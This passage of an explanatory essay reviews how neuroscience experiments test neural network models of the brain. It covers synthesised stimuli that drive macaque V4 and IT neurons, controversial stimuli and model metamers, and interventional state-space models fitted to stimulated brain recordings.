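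*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that predicted responses in the auditory cortex even though they had learned only from text. Longer written words tend to contain more sounds, so the models might have succeeded by tracking word length. When Toneva's team located and disrupted the information about word length, the models could no longer predict the responses. This is direct evidence that these predictions depended on that information. Measuring how the same disruption changes the models' next-word predictions would show whether they also rely on word length to predict the next word.

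### Images that control neurons

Researchers can test a network against the brain without altering either by using the network to design new stimuli. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo fitted a linear mapping from a vision network to individual recording sites in macaque V4. They then synthesised images that the model predicted would drive a chosen site beyond its highest response to natural images, or drive one site while keeping the others quiet. The synthetic images pushed sites beyond their usual range and gave substantial though imperfect control over single sites, which showed that the mapping was not limited to images like those used to fit it.

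Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, count the experiment by Bashivan and colleagues as progress in prediction and control, but not yet as an explanation of object recognition. The experiment traced effects from the image to V4, but not from V4 to what the monkey recognised, and neurons driven beyond their normal range may not work as they usually do. Grujičić and Illari also point out that Bashivan and colleagues matched V4 with a layer in the usual hierarchical order, which conflicts with Sexton and Love's finding that V4 worked best with later layers. The results may be compatible if most of V4's activity reflects intermediate visual features and a small part reflects object categories. Controlling V4 would then depend mainly on the visual features, and controlling VGG-16's decision would depend on the object categories.

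Newer experiments use synthesized stimuli to choose between models. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial images. The two networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well at many sites in the face-selective parts of macaque IT. For five reliable sites per monkey, they used each network to create 11 versions of each of 10 photographs, which were predicted to change the neural response in regular steps.

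The correlation between intended and recorded responses averaged 0.86 in the first monkey and 0.71 in the second with the robust network's images, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 with the standard network's. The robust network had changed the outlines of faces, while the standard network had mainly changed textures such as hair and fur. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports similar success with an adversarially trained transformer, so the advantage is not specific to ResNets.

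Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* how models that predict neural responses equally well can differ in how well they control them. Suppose a neuron responds only to feature 1, with a weight of 1, and a regression wrongly gives feature 2 a weight of 2. Feature 1 has a variance of 1 across natural images, but feature 2 has a variance of only 0.01. The wrong weight therefore adds only 2² × 0.01 = 0.04 to the variance of the prediction error, and R² is still 0.96. A stimulus synthesised to raise the predicted response as efficiently as possible changes feature 2 twice as much as feature 1. The neuron ignores feature 2, so its response rises by only a fifth of the predicted amount.

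Like feature 2, fine patterns with high spatial frequencies vary little in natural images. The theory also explains why some models that cannot control neurons can still predict which of another model's images will control them. If those images change only feature 1, a wrong weight on feature 2 does not make the predictions worse.

A failure of control may therefore come from the fitted readout rather than the network. The standard ResNet-50 might contain suitable features that the regression combined badly. Adversarial training could reduce this problem by making a network less sensitive to fine patterns, without making it more brain-like in other ways. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared only task-relevant information and found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary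 networks were. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) likewise concludes that a robust network does not necessarily categorise images as people do.

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), whose work Prince and colleagues cite as a precursor, applied this approach to language. They used language models to find sentences that would drive or suppress activity in the human language network. The sentences had the intended effects, although the models' predictions could have failed for sentences chosen to be extreme. This result supports using the fitted model to predict brain responses, but it does not identify which features the language model uses to predict words.

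### Controversial stimuli and metamers

Experimenters can also choose stimuli for which rival models make very different predictions. Suppose two models predict 10 and 11 spikes for a typical photograph, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Each presentation then gives an average of 1²/(2 × 5²) = 0.02 nats of evidence, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 150 presentations. If the models predict 20 and 2 spikes for a synthesised image, one presentation gives an average of 6.5 nats, which is more than enough for those odds. In the theory of He and colleagues, this amounts to choosing the actions that make D* large.

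Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced these "controversial stimuli" in 2020 to compare networks as models of human cognition. When two models make incompatible predictions about an image, at least one must be wrong. Prince and colleagues applied the method to their standard and robust networks, using images that one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses, though the problem of badly fitted readouts applies here too.

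A model metamer is a synthetic stimulus that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural stimulus, although the two may look or sound very different. If the layer discards the same information as human perception, people should recognise both stimuli as the same thing. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that biological and artificial networks discard different information.

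If a layer fails this test, no readout of its activations can explain why a person perceives the two stimuli differently. The activations are the same for both stimuli, so any function of them gives the same prediction for both, and the person must be using information that the layer has lost. The result directly identifies differences that this layer of the artificial network does not encode. It could also rule out an interpretability account in which the layer represents whatever distinguishes the two stimuli.

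### Stimulating the brain to test a fitted model

The models in these experiments predict responses to stimuli. To test a model of how neural activity changes from moment to moment, researchers can disturb the activity itself. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, from November 2026, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues build the disturbance into the model:

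*x*(*t* + 1) = *m* ⊙ *g*(*x*(*t*)) + *Bu*(*t*) + noise

Here *x* is a list of latent variables, *g* is the rule for how they normally change, and *u* is the stimulation. The matrix *B* specifies which variables the stimulation reaches. The mask *m*, which multiplies each variable separately (⊙), is 0 for those variables and 1 for the rest. The intervention is called "hard" because a stimulated variable no longer depends on its past.

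Without interventions, a model that stores the values of two arms, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, can be indistinguishable from one that stores their sum and difference. If an experimenter sets *Q*₁, both the sum and the difference change, so in the second model the mask cuts both off from their past values. That model then predicts that *Q*₂ will also stop depending on its past, whereas in the true system *Q*₂ still does.

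Tolle and colleagues prove that the latent variables and their dynamics are identifiable, apart from the variables' order, scale and zero point, under these main conditions:

- Different latent states always produce different noise-free recordings, and the relation between the two is smooth.
- The next state depends only on the current one and the stimulation, through a smooth rule, with Gaussian noise in every latent dimension. In at least one state, small changes in different directions must have distinguishable effects.
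- The interventions are hard, and the experimenter knows when and how strongly each input was applied. The model can learn which latent variables the input reaches.
- Any latent state can occur, both with and without each intervention.
- For every pair of latent variables, some intervention reaches one and not the other.

They tested the method on three simulated accounts of decision-making: activity that decays to a single resting state, a line attractor, and a system with two stable states. Recordings of these systems can look alike when nothing disturbs the activity. A version of the model limited to linear dynamics recovered the first two systems but merged the two stable states of the third into one. The nonlinear version recovered all three. In further simulations of the two-state system, accuracy rose from near chance with no interventions to near its maximum with about 600 interventions.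 Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing.

Those simulations also showed that models could reconstruct recordings almost perfectly while getting the latent dynamics wrong. A model's accuracy in predicting a whole trial from its starting state was a much better guide to whether its dynamics were right.

Tolle and colleagues then used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one macaque, stimulated at 12 sites, and from the brain of one person with epilepsy, stimulated at 50. In both, the nonlinear model predicted the course of activity after stimulation better than the linear model did. For a site in the human brain that they had excluded from training, the nonlinear model's predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model's. However, that site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and the proof does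 not cover new sites. The better predictions show that the dynamics are probably nonlinear, but many nonlinear mechanisms could have produced the same result.

The conditions are also hard to meet in a real brain. An unrecorded neuron that affects the recorded ones, like the one in the chain, can violate the first condition. Electrical stimulation may add to a neuron's activity without making that activity independent of its past. In simulations, the method still worked with somewhat softer interventions. Tolle and colleagues suggest that silencing neurons with light may come closer to a hard intervention.

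None of this tests an artificial network, because the fitted model describes only the brain that supplied the recordings. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used topographic networks, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, to choose where to stimulate two macaques, and the stimulation shifted the animals' visual choices. Stimulating the selected sites might have had no effect on behaviour, so the experiment tests the step from neurons to choices, which was missing from the V4 study. Researchers can disturb such a network in the same way, by raising the activations of neighbouring units. If matched disturbances shift the network's and the animal's choices in similar ways, the results support the claim that activity at corresponding places has similar effects on the behaviour of both systems.
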